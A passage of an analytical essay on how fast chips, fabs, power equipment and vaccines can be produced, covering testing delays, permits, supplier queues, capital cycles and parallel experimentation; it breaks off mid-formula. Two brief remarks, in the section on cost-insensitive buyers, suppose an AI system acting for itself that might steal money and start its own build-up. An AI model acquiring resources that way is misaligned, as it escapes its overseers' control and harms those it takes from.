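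An airliner's structure has to survive tens of thousands of flights, which engineers simulate by repeatedly loading and unloading a full airframe. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, can certify the aircraft before this test is finished. Until the test ends, no aircraft in service may exceed half the number of flight cycles that the test airframe has completed.

Medicines are the strongest example of a long physical delay. The 12-month guideline for patients applies to drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening. Giving a drug to 36,500 people for one day would produce as many patient-days as giving it to 100 people for a year, but it couldn't reveal harm that takes months to develop. Raising the dose to speed up the test might cause different harm, as too much heat does in a chip. Storage tests add less delay because a company can run them during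 the clinical trials.

### How much of the wait is physical

The physical minimum for a test is the time the slowest important failure takes to appear under the harshest conditions that don't change how the product fails. For chips, nobody has shown that this is close to 1,000 hours. Analog Devices gives an acceleration factor of 258 for a test at 150°C, so about 300 hours would cover the same nine years if the hotter test caused the same failures. JEDEC's rules for memory chips also show that test lengths depend partly on convenience. Makers test how many times a memory can store and erase data, but if 500 hours is too short to bring every part of a large memory to its rated limit, they do as many operations as fit in that time.

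Customer caution also adds to the delay. JEDEC recommends that suppliers and customers agree on the sampling plan. It also requires makers to requalify a chip after process changes that could affect its reliability, which discourages them from improving the process once customers have accepted it. If a chip fails a test and the fix requires new wafers, three months of production and another six weeks of testing add about four and a half months.

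The order of regulatory steps matters most in medicine. Companies usually complete a small trial before they start a larger one, because the small trial may reveal a danger before thousands of people take the drug. The review that follows is mostly paperwork, so more staff or capable AI could shorten it without removing any test. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. Makers can also produce the drug while they wait for approval, as emergency programmes have done.

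### When the maker is also the user

JEDEC writes standards partly to prevent misunderstandings between manufacturers and purchasers. An AI developer that made chips for its own data centres would have no purchaser to convince. It could install the chips as soon as they worked and run the life test on a sample at the same time, so the test would not delay their use. If the chips ran at 85°C in use and 125°C on test, the sample would age about ten times as fast as the rest. A heat-driven fault that appears after a year of use would show up in the sample within about six weeks, leaving more than ten months to make replacements.

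The developer could also accept a shorter chip life. If it planned to replace its chips every two years, it wouldn't need proof that they could last for nine. It would risk losing the cost of any chips it made before the test found a fault, but a developer in a hurry might consider that loss small.

The developer would still have good reasons to keep some tests. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a mean time between failures of 434,000 hours, a chip would fail about every four hours, and each failure could interrupt a training job that used the whole cluster. Chips that give wrong answers without stopping are worse, because the developer may not notice. JEDEC's early-failure test takes only 48 to 168 hours, so skipping it would save little time.

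Early installation is riskiest when the whole fleet shares a wear-out fault that heat doesn't speed up. Testing the sample would then not reveal the fault in advance unless the developer knew which other stress to apply. Many of the chips could fail within a few months of one another. Using more than one design would limit the loss but add debugging work.

Robots are harder to test in advance because their gears and bearings wear out with use. An owner could put them to work early and replace parts as it learned how long they lasted. If no people worked nearby, the owner would lose only money and output in most breakdowns. But an owner can't waive tests that protect other people. For example, an aircraft that carries passengers needs certification even if its manufacturer also operates it.

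## Construction, permits and equipment delivery

An owner that makes chips for its own use can postpone some life tests, but it still needs a building, a power supply and machines before it can make any. Physical processes seem to account for little of the time needed to get these in place, even in the fast Taiwanese case described earlier.

| Stage | What mainly sets its duration | Main kind of delay |
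|---|---|---|
| Permits | Number of agencies and the order of their reviews | Rules and choices |
| Site work | Soil, drainage and access roads | Physical on soft ground, otherwise choice |
| Structure | Size and skill of crews, hours worked | Choice, and queues for crews |
| Utilities | Grid connection and electrical equipment | Queues and rules |
| Tool delivery | Suppliers' capacity | Queues |
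| Commissioning | Trained crews and the faults they find | Missing knowledge, and queues for crews |

### Ground, frame and utilities

Soft clay is the main case in which the site limits how fast a factory can be built. A heavy building squeezes water out of the clay, and the ground keeps sinking until the water has drained away, which can take years. The time grows with the square of the distance the water has to travel, so engineers shorten it to months by pushing vertical drains into the clay a metre or two apart. They can also avoid most of the wait by driving piles down to firmer ground.

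A government can do the site work before any company asks for it. Singapore has four industrial estates with power and roads already in place for chipmakers, according to VerWey. Some of the buildings there come with chilled water, gas supplies and protection against vibration.

How fast the frame goes up depends mostly on how many people work on it and for how many hours a day. Tesla's Shanghai car plant, a simpler building than a fab, went from groundbreaking to trial production within 2019. Supplying the site with water and power depends more on outsiders. VerWey cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and that a leading one uses as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. The builder can lay its own pipes and cables, but connecting to the grid requires a utility's approval and large transformers, and there are queues for both.

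### Concrete as a test case

Concrete hardens as cement reacts with water, and it takes about a month to reach full strength. Sceptics sometimes cite this as a delay that intelligence cannot shorten. A typical mix at 20°C reaches roughly 40 per cent of its 28-day strength after three days and two-thirds after a week.

Builders continue before the 28 days are up. They often remove the moulds from a wall the next day, because the wall has to support little more than its own weight. A floor usually needs 70 to 75 per cent of its design strength before they remove the main supports, and it needs full strength only when the heavy machines arrive months later.

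A builder can save time by ordering stronger concrete than the design requires. If a floor needs a strength of 30 megapascals and the crew pours a 45-megapascal mix, the floor reaches 30 in about a week. A mix with finer cement reaches that strength in a few days, and the special cements that crews use to repair runways can carry traffic within hours.

Heat also makes concrete harden faster. The Arrhenius formula from the previous section applies to cement as well as to chips, with an activation energy of about 0.4 eV. Concrete at 60°C therefore hardens about seven times as fast as concrete at 20°C, so a week's hardening takes about a day. Precast concrete factories already use steam to do this. Much above 70°C, the chemistry changes and the concrete may expand and crack years later. This limits how fast heated concrete can harden, but the minimum time is closer to a day than to a month.

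Very thick foundations can crack if the middle gets much hotter than the surface. Cement gives off heat as it hardens, and that heat takes about 12 days to spread through a metre of concrete. To limit the temperature difference, engineers choose a slower-hardening mix or run cold water through pipes inside the foundation. Crews can usually carry on with other work while it cools.

Suppose a building has five levels and the concrete in each must harden for a week before work starts on the next. Hardening adds 35 days to the critical path. A mix that is ready in two days cuts this to 10, and the 25 days saved are about 7 per cent of the construction time for a shell that takes a year. A steel frame has its full strength when it arrives. Precast concrete columns and panels harden in a factory while the crew prepares the ground, which takes most of the hardening off the critical path. However,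 the builder may have to wait for a steel or precast supplier.

Concrete can take longer to dry than to harden. Many floor coatings fail on damp concrete, and a common rule of thumb is a month of drying for each 25 millimetres of thickness, so a 150-millimetre slab would need six months. Builders avoid most of this wait with dehumidifiers, or with a primer that seals the moisture in.

### Permits

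In VerWey's figures, construction times vary considerably by location. Japanese fabs took an average of 584 days from the start of construction to production, South Korean ones 620, and those in the Americas 736. Plant size doesn't seem to explain much of the variation. China's 32 largest fabs, each able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 655 days on average, slightly less than the world average for fabs of all sizes.

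VerWey attributes part of the American delay to permits, but his data cannot show this directly because they exclude the time before construction. Permits would lengthen the period he measures only if crews had to stop work to wait for one, or if the finished plant needed one before it could operate.

His evidence on permits comes from government reports. A 2017 White House report found that permits under the Clean Air Act could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later set a target of six months. Environmental impact statements under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took an average of 4.5 years across 1,276 cases from 2010 to 2018. But these are the most demanding NEPA reviews, and they cover projects such as highways as well as factories. NEPA also applies only to "major federal actions", so a privately funded fab might not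 need a review.

Federal subsidies for chip plants risked triggering review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), because a grant could turn a private project into a federal action. The *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024) removed much of that risk. It exempts a subsidised project from NEPA review if work began by the end of 2024, if the aid is a loan or loan guarantee, or if grants cover no more than 10 per cent of the cost. It also exempts expansions of existing sites that don't more than double the developed area or supporting infrastructure. A project may still need a review if it involves the federal government in some other way, such as by using federal land.

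The exemption covers only part of the paperwork. State and local governments issue most environmental permits, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, by the think tank CSIS. In Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024), Harry Manin of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, warns that the law may leave people who live near the plants to rely on protections in subsidy contracts, which don't always include them.

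Federal reviews became lighter again in 2025. In May the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much a NEPA review must cover, and in July President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

A regulator can also save time without allowing more pollution. VerWey describes a flexible air permit that let Intel make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes at its plant in Aloha, Oregon, without a new review for each one, as long as total emissions stayed under an agreed limit. The permit saved Intel hundreds of business days and helped with yield learning, since engineers can't test a process change while waiting for permission to make it.

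### The Texas pause of 2026

Governments can also add delays during a boom. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas halted grid approvals for new data centres until regulators had audited them, as Paul Cobler reported for The Texas Tribune in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026). ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had more than 1,800 projects in its queue, with requests totalling 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. About 90 per cent of the new requests came from data centres.

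On 21 September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits. The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) noted that the order had no fixed end date. Campaigners then found that some permits were still going through. The state's environmental agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

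The agency returned to normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after the order. ERCOT was due to report its audit findings on 10 December, more than four months after the grid pause began. Abbott had meanwhile lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised her own pause until lawmakers passed stricter rules.

The pause probably delayed much less than 474 gigawatts of construction. The head of the state's utility commission said that much of the load in the queue will never arrive (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). Some developers apply in several places for what may be a single project, and a 2025 state law makes them disclose duplicate requests within Texas. The grid pause also didn't apply to data centres with their own power plants or those that need only 25 to 75 megawatts (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered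 a 'pause' on data center approvals*). A project that already faced a two-year wait for a transformer might lose no time from a four-month pause if it could still order the transformer during the pause.

Even so, the episode counts against forecasts that leave out regulation. In his fastest scenarios, Binder assumes that advanced AI eliminates regulatory time entirely. Texas had courted data centres, but its governor slowed them down because their rapid growth worried residents about electricity bills and water. A much faster build-up would probably provoke more opposition. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that New York went further than Texas, with a statewide moratorium.

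Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own electricity, as Chevron plans to do for a Microsoft data centre in West Texas. But they then need gas turbines, so they may end up waiting for equipment instead of approval.

### Turbines and transformers

GE Vernova is one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines. It ended 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved, and was expanding production towards about 20 gigawatts a year. At that rate, the last customer in line would wait about four years. This wait is the backlog divided by annual output, so it is almost no guide to how long one turbine takes to build.

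Expansion shortens the wait less than one might expect, because the expansion itself takes time. Suppose the company could double its output to 40 gigawatts a year after two years of expansion. It would deliver 40 gigawatts during those two years and the remaining 40 in the third, so the last customer would wait three years instead of four. If the expansion took one year, that customer would wait two and a half years.

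Parts are the main obstacle to expanding turbine production faster. The blades in the hottest part of a turbine are nickel-alloy castings, and makers often grow each one as a single crystal to withstand the heat. Only a few foundries can do this to the required standard, and they also supply jet engine makers. A new foundry needs furnaces and trained staff, and its blades must pass qualification.

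The queue is an even larger share of the wait for transformers. Buyers of the largest ones have recently waited two to four years, but Binder puts the manufacturing time at about three months. If the lead time is 30 months, the maker is not working on that transformer for 27 of them, or 90 per cent of the wait. The three months include some physical waiting, such as the days the paper insulation must dry in a vacuum oven before the maker fills the tank with oil. Much of the rest is skilled work, such as winding the coils, which more workers or capable robots could do on several transformers at once.

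### One lithography machine and its suppliers

The hardest queue to avoid is for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

Each machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The German company Trumpf builds the laser, and Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, develops the light source. Glass and air both absorb this light, so the machine directs it with mirrors in a vacuum. Zeiss, also a German company, makes the mirrors. It spends many months polishing each one, repeatedly measuring the surface and correcting errors far smaller than a nanometre. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, tests it and takes it apart for shipping. VerWey quotes ASML as saying that one machine fills 40 freight containers, which travel on 20 trucks and three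 cargo planes.

Rough industry estimates put assembly of an EUV machine at four to five months, or seven to nine with installation in the customer's fab. Lead times are about 12 to 18 months. Part of the difference may be time that Zeiss and other suppliers spend making components for that machine, rather than time in a queue. If they kept finished mirrors in stock, a new order could go straight to assembly. The build time therefore depends on whether one starts from finished parts or from raw materials, and the difference is much larger for an EUV machine than for a transformer.

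When demand was high in the early 2020s, ASML saved time by shipping some machines before it had finished testing them at its own factory. It completed the tests at the customer's fab.

ASML sold 18 EUV machines in 2018, 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024, according to its annual reports. Sales nearly tripled in the first five years, doubling about every three years, and then fell. In 2022 the company told investors it planned to be able to make 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 figure is a poor guide to how many ASML could make if customers wanted more. But the plan also supports the sceptics, since ASML expected to need three or four years to reach 90 even with strong demand.

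After delivery, technicians commission the machine by reassembling it, aligning its mirrors and checking that its patterns line up with those from the other machines in the fab. A plant with 2,000 tools and 50 connections to each has about 100,000 connections to make and test. Crews can work on many tools at once, so the total time depends largely on how many trained people are available and how long they take to trace faults such as a small gas leak. An AI system that guided less experienced technicians could let more people do the work and help them find faults faster. Crews would still have to pump out vacuum chambers and often heat them to drive off water, which can take hours or days.

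### Whether queues limit the speed of a build-up

The sceptics conclude from such backlogs that suppliers would have to expand before anyone could build many more fabs or power stations. Binder replies that a backlog measures demand, not build time. His growth model therefore uses manufacturing times, such as 12 months for a ship's hull and 9 to 12 months for an aircraft, and leaves out the time an order spends waiting.

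That is the right choice for the question he uses his model to answer. If every industry grows in step, turbine-making capacity grows with demand and no long queue forms. But a build-up that began now would start with today's backlogs and only a handful of suppliers for some parts. Buyers who paid to jump the queue would only make others wait longer, so in the first few years the time a supplier needs to expand matters more than the time it needs to make one machine.

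The total time depends on whether suppliers expand at the same time. Suppose Zeiss needs 24 months to enlarge its mirror workshops, ASML needs 18 months to enlarge its assembly halls, and a chipmaker needs 20 months to build a fab. The three projects would take 62 months if each company waited for the one before it to finish, but only 24 if all three started at once. The first additional machine would still need several months for mirrors and about nine for assembly and installation, so it might start running after about three years. An AI system that planned the whole chain could save two years without speeding up any single project, but it would have to persuade each company to invest before its customers had placed orders, which suppliers are usually reluctant to do.

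Mines could take longer than any of these factories. VerWey cites a 2021 White House report that gives ten years as a reasonable minimum for developing a new source of a critical mineral, not counting permits. That figure is an industry benchmark for commercial projects, so financial caution may account for a good deal of it. The wait for new mines would matter only if a build-up needed more of some mineral than existing mines, stockpiles and substitutes could provide.

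The strongest evidence for the sceptics would be a minimum expansion time for the few irreplaceable suppliers, above all the makers of EUV mirrors and turbine blades. ASML's sales growth reflects what these companies did when they had to make a profit and avoid overbuilding, so it doesn't show how quickly they could expand for a customer who would pay for new capacity even if it went unused.

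## Investment cycles and actors who do not mind the cost

Chipmakers and their suppliers are slow to expand partly because building too much has ruined some rivals. Two memory makers, Qimonda in Germany and Elpida in Japan, went bankrupt in 2009 and 2012 after prices collapsed. Such failures are part of a pattern called the capital cycle, in which high prices lead several firms to build at once. Their plants open years later, often together, and the extra supply drives prices down. Firms that have just lost money then put off building, so the industry has too little capacity when demand recovers.

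Memory chips, which hold the data a processor works on, go through sharp booms and slumps because buyers can easily switch between makers. At the bottom of the last slump, in early 2023, the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Around then, Willy Shih of Harvard Business School talked to an executive who was waiting for the right point in the cycle to start a new fab. Shih now says the right time was when they spoke (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*). On VerWey's average of 682 days, a fab begun in mid-2023 would have started production by mid-2025.

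Waiting does not always cause that much delay. SK Hynix, the South Korean company that is the second-largest memory maker, announced a fab called M15X in 2022, put it on hold during the slump and resumed work in April 2024. It had planned to finish in early 2025 and opened the cleanroom in October 2025, so the pause delayed the plant by less than a year. The company expects M15X to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). That is about 32 months after work resumed, and most of that time goes to building, equipping and ramping up the plant.

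### Why a firm may wait to build a profitable plant

A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Suppose one costs $20 billion, and the firm thinks demand is equally likely to last or to collapse. After running costs, the plant will earn $36 billion over its life if demand lasts and $8 billion if it collapses. Building now makes an average profit of $2 billion, so it looks worthwhile.

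But suppose the firm could wait a year and find out whether demand will last. If it does, the firm builds late and loses $4 billion of sales. If demand collapses, the firm doesn't build and loses nothing. Waiting is worth $6 billion on average, three times as much as building at once.

| Choice | Profit if demand lasts | Profit if demand collapses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $16 billion | −$12 billion | $2 billion |
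| Wait a year | $12 billion | 0 | $6 billion |
| Build now, with a customer's guarantee of $10 billion | $16 billion | −$2 billion | $7 billion |

In the last row, a customer promises to pay the firm $10 billion if demand collapses and nothing if it lasts. This promise makes building now the better choice for the firm and costs the customer $5 billion on average.

An owner that valued time more would not need a guarantee. In this example, it would build now if a year's delay in the good case cost it more than $12 billion, rather than $4 billion. A government that feared losing a war, or an AI developer that feared losing its lead, might easily value a year at more than that.

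Real firms also risk losing customers to competitors that build while they wait, which is one reason several firms end up building at the same time.

### The memory shortage

The present shortage shows how chipmakers behave when money is plentiful. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked chips of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. In August, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030 and any later downturn to be gradual, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026). The company repeated the 2030 forecast in October. Samsung, the largest memory maker, says only that the market will stay tight through 2028, according to Khaleej Times (*Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns*, 2026).

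SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division are each on course to spend less on capacity in a year than they earn in three months. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. The company made 83.3 trillion won in operating profit in the third quarter alone, and it plans to return 100 trillion to shareholders, partly from gains on an investment in another chipmaker. Samsung's chip division raised its capital spending for the year by 62 per cent to 76.8 trillion won, but made 106.5 trillion in operating profit in the third quarter.

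Some of that gap may reflect a shortage of finished cleanrooms and tools, and both companies plan much higher spending in 2027. But they are also cautious. SK Hynix says it will keep the size and timing of its investment flexible, Evertiq reports, which leaves it the option to wait. Investors are nervous too, and SK Hynix's shares have lost about half their value since the middle of the year.

The caution may prove sensible. The research firm TrendForce expects DRAM prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, when new fabs open and demand may be weaker, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. It expects flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, to be in surplus as early as 2027, as 聯合新聞網 reports in *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂*. The Swiss retailer Digitec's *Trendforce* points out that predicting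 scarcity helps memory makers in price negotiations. TrendForce's forecast is also newer, and it covers ordinary DRAM, so HBM could remain scarce while DRAM prices fall.

Whichever forecast is right, high prices have been slow to produce new capacity. Roytburg reported in May that the main makers' new fabs would not reach volume production until late 2027 or 2028. In March, Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that obtaining more wafers takes at least four to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. The think tank CIGI says in *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* that building and equipping a new fab takes two years or more. If both figures are right, planning, finance, queues and ramp-up may account for up to half of Chey's estimate.

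### Buyers who would not wait

The reply to the sceptics is that none of this would hold back a cost-insensitive actor, meaning a state, firm or AI system willing to pay far above the commercial price to save time. Some of these actors are freer than others to ignore cost. An AI developer may be desperate to expand, but it usually borrows money that it has to repay, and worries about financing have already hurt chip stocks. A state can tax or print money, although voters can limit what it builds, as the Texas pause showed.

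Some states may face less resistance than others. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial build-up, and might win it even if they lost the race to develop advanced AI. An AI system acting for itself would have no voters or shareholders to answer to, but would first need to earn, borrow or steal the money to build.

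The simplest step for an actor who does not mind the cost is to guarantee purchases, and AI firms already do a mild version of this. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large customers, including the big cloud companies, that typically last five years and keep the price within an agreed range. These agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung has signed 10 customers and wants such contracts to cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity by 2030. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that these contracts could reduce the swings in the market.

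A five-year contract covers only part of the risk of a new plant. If the customer signs when construction begins and the plant takes two and a half years to open, the contract guarantees two and a half years of sales. A buyer who does not mind the cost could offer a ten-year contract or pay for the whole plant. It could also give guarantees to every firm in a supply chain, so that mirror makers, lithography companies and chipmakers would all expand at once instead of waiting for one another's orders.

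### Longer hours and spare machines

Paying for more shifts can also speed up the work itself. A crew on a single shift works about 40 of the week's 168 hours. Four or five crews in rotation could keep a site going all the time, so a job that takes a year at 40 hours a week might in theory take three months. The actual speedup would be smaller, because night work is slower and some tasks depend on deliveries. There would be no speedup where builders already work day and night, or where the region has only one experienced crew. Fabs already run around the clock, so longer hours would not shorten the time wafers spend on the line.

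Spare machines would shorten that time. In a simple queueing model, the wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the tools are busy. Lowering u from 90 to 70 per cent reduces this ratio from 9 to about 2.3, so the wait falls by roughly three-quarters. The wafer in the earlier example, which waited for 62 of its 90 days, would then wait for about 16 and finish in 44.

To keep the same output at 70 per cent utilisation, the plant would need about 29 per cent more tools, or some 570 more in a fab of 2,000. Few commercial owners would accept so much idle equipment. An owner in a hurry might think it worthwhile, because each learning round would be 46 days shorter and eight rounds would take about a year less. The extra tools would speed up every wafer on the line, not just a few priority batches.

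### Accepting low yield

An owner who does not mind the cost could also start using a plant's output while its yield is still low. Suppose a wafer has room for 70 large AI processors and costs $20,000 to make. At 80 per cent yield it gives 56 working chips at about $360 each, and at 20 per cent it gives 14 at about $1,430 each. The extra $1,070 would matter little to a buyer who pays tens of thousands of dollars for a finished AI processor.

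Low yield moves the bottleneck from learning to equipment, because a plant has to process more wafers to make the same number of working chips. A plant that planned to start 10,000 wafers a month at 80 per cent yield would have to start 40,000 at 20 per cent, which would take about four times as many tools. If the original plan called for 15 EUV lithography machines, the plant would now need about 60, more than ASML sold worldwide in 2024.

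An owner with a fixed set of tools can still gain by accepting low yield. If yield rises steadily from 20 to 80 per cent over 18 months, an owner who uses every working chip gets an average yield of 50 per cent, or about 63 per cent of what a mature plant would have made in that time, while one who waits for 80 per cent gets nothing until the 18 months are over. Chipmakers already ship chips from immature processes for this reason, and they make some faulty ones usable by switching off the damaged parts.

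This works only if a reasonable share of the chips function. At the 2 per cent yield calculated earlier for a large chip on an immature process, the owner would need 40 times as many wafers as at 80 per cent.

### Operation Warp Speed

The best-known recent attempt to save time by spending money was Operation Warp Speed, the US government's covid-19 vaccine programme. Drug companies normally put off large-scale production until a product is close to approval, because many candidates fail. The government took on much of that risk so that companies could run trials and large-scale production at the same time. It launched the programme in May 2020 with about $10 billion, and by the autumn the budget had grown to about $18 billion, roughly a third of one day's US economic output.

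The contracts used several of the methods described above. In July 2020 the government guaranteed to buy 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine for $1.95 billion if regulators authorised it. It gave Moderna money for development and trials, and in August it ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. It also paid a contract manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions, $628 million, mostly to reserve space in its factories.

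Pfizer and Moderna both began their final trials on 27 July 2020. The Food and Drug Administration authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Vaccinations could begin on 14 December because the doses already existed. Early in 2021 Pfizer said that a batch took about 110 days from the first step to finished vials. If Pfizer had started production only after authorisation, even with a complete factory, the first doses would have arrived around the end of March.

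Pfizer still took 116 days from the start of the trial to apply for authorisation. Participants received two doses three weeks apart, and the regulator wanted about two months of follow-up after the second dose for at least half of them. The dosing interval and follow-up took up about 80 of those days for a typical participant. More spending on factories could not have shortened this period, although the regulator could have accepted less evidence.

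Production was also slower than planned. The programme had aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By 30 January companies had released 63.7 million, according to the US Government Accountability Office. It found that manufacturers had trouble getting materials and hiring trained staff. Pfizer had already cut its 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because raw materials arrived late.

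Paying for capacity before a plant can run the process reliably can go wrong, as it did at Emergent. Its Baltimore factory made two vaccines, and ingredients from one contaminated a batch of the other, Johnson & Johnson's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Production there stopped in April 2021.

The programme is good evidence that a rich buyer can get production started before approval. It is weaker evidence about how fast someone could build a fab, because companies mostly expanded or adapted existing plants, and a batch of vaccine needs far fewer steps than an advanced wafer.

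### What it costs to shorten a project

Economists have studied this trade-off mainly in commercial projects. For *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation* (1971), Edwin Mansfield and colleagues asked managers to estimate how the cost of developing new products would have changed with the schedule. Faster development generally cost more. Samuel Graves, who reviewed the research in 1989, estimated that each 1 per cent cut in development time usually raised the cost by 1 to 2 per cent.

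A firm in a hurry spends more because it starts some steps before it has the results of earlier ones and then has to redo them. It also adds people who get in one another's way, or pays for several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did with competing ways of making bomb material.

Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool named this problem "time compression diseconomies" in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989). These arise when spending at twice the rate for half the time produces less than the original plan. In one of their examples, a business student may not learn as much in one year as in two, even with twice as much of every input except time. Yield learning has the same problem wherever one experiment depends on the result of another.

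These studies can't settle whether a hard floor exists, because they cover only modest changes to ordinary schedules. Suppose a project normally takes 36 months, and small cuts raise its cost by 1.5 per cent for each 1 per cent of time saved. That would fit a cost curve with no floor, where the rate stays the same however short the schedule becomes. It would also fit a curve where cost is inversely proportional to the time above a 12-month floor.

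| Project time | Cost with no floor | Cost with a 12-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.0 times normal | 1.0 times normal |
| 32 months | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 24 months | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 18 months | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 14 months | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| 12 months | 5.2 | Impossible at any price |

At 32 months the two curves are almost the same, so a researcher with data only from commercial projects could not tell them apart. They diverge at shorter schedules, which only a cost-insensitive actor would pay for. Optimists assume the first curve when they extend the commercial estimates to very short schedules. Sceptics who treat current schedules as nearly the minimum assume something like the second.

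### Where more money only raises the price

Spending more doesn't help much when every buyer wants an input whose supply can't grow for years. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* puts DRAM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at more than $192.6 billion. It was $53.58 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). Revenue grew by a factor of 3.6 in nine months, far faster than anyone could have added fabs, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

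The effect also shows up in the budgets of AI firms, which buy the memory. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the large cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 98 per cent in 2026 and by another 50 per cent in 2027. It expected memory to take 47 per cent of the total in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, with $105 left after paying for memory, and $297 in 2027, with $95 left. They would therefore spend less on processors, buildings and power in 2027 than in 2026, even though their budgets would grow by half. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue for 2027, so the drop in other spending may be smaller.

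A single buyer can still get more by outbidding others. Memory makers have moved wafers from phones and computers to HBM, and servers now take 60 to 70 per cent of memory, up from around 30 per cent before the AI boom, according to Roytburg. But that source is running out, because if servers take 65 per cent, giving them the other 35 per cent would increase their supply by only about half. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM are sold out through 2029, so a new buyer in a hurry might have to pay existing customers to give up their orders, though a state could seize supplies instead.

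Binder expects something similar at the start of an industrial explosion. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. He adds that idle and underused factories would increase production because it would be more profitable. That would help with goods that many ordinary factories can make, such as the weapons that governments converted car plants to produce in wartime. It would not help much with advanced memory or EUV machines, whose makers have little suitable idle capacity.

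A builder that does not mind the cost can therefore do the most about delays that come from caution, such as waiting for approval or for proof of demand. Money also helps when the builder can hire more workers or needs only a small share of what a large market supplies. If the builder depends on a few suppliers that are already at full capacity, it has to pay for their expansion and wait while they build. A state that expected a race could pay those suppliers years in advance to hold spare capacity. An AI system that began its own build-up only after it became capable would be too late to do this, unless someone else had already paid for the capacity.

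## Running pilot lines and experiments in parallel

A builder who can pay suppliers to expand can also pay for more experiments. Optimists argue that such a builder could run far more experiments in each round of yield learning and so need fewer rounds.

Developers can run work in parallel in three ways. A government or company can back rival technologies for the same job and keep whichever works first. It can build several copies of one pilot line, the small production line on which engineers develop a process before full-scale production. Or it can treat the wafers in a single batch differently and compare the results. None of these makes a wafer go through the line faster, so their value depends on how many rounds of experiments they save.

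### Breadth and depth

The breadth of a search is the number of trials in one round, and its depth is the number of rounds that must run in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. Money can pay for many more trials in each round, but depth sets the minimum time. A search with a depth of four takes at least as long as four rounds, whether each round has ten trials or ten thousand.

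Suppose engineers suspect that ten process settings, such as the length of an etch and the thickness of a film, may matter, and they want to try two values of each. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Changing one setting per round would take about ten rounds and might miss settings that work only together. The engineers could instead test every combination in one round by giving each its own wafer. At $20,000 per wafer, this would cost about $20 million, roughly a thousandth of the price of a large fab.

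Suppose the metal plugs are initially so bad that no current reaches the transistors. Some of the 1,024 combinations produce working plugs, and tests on those wafers show for the first time that the transistors leak. If none of the ten settings affects the leak, the engineers need a second round to fix it, no matter how many wafers they ran in the first.

They could have avoided the second round by guessing that the transistors might leak and including a remedy as an eleventh setting. An AI system that foresaw more of the possible faults could therefore test more settings at once instead of running more rounds. How far this works depends on how the faults interact. If a working chip needs two particular changes and the engineers choose the settings at random, a quarter of the wafers will have both. If it needs 20 particular changes, only about one wafer in a million will have them all, and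 a fab that started 100,000 wafers a month would take ten months to make a million.

The sceptics' strongest argument therefore rests on faults that engineers fail to predict. Nobody knows how many such faults a new process has, or how many a much more capable engineer would have predicted.

### The fastest of many teams

Rival teams save time in a different way, because the builder can use whichever finishes first. If their project times are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the expected time of the fastest is

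fastest time = μ − c × σ

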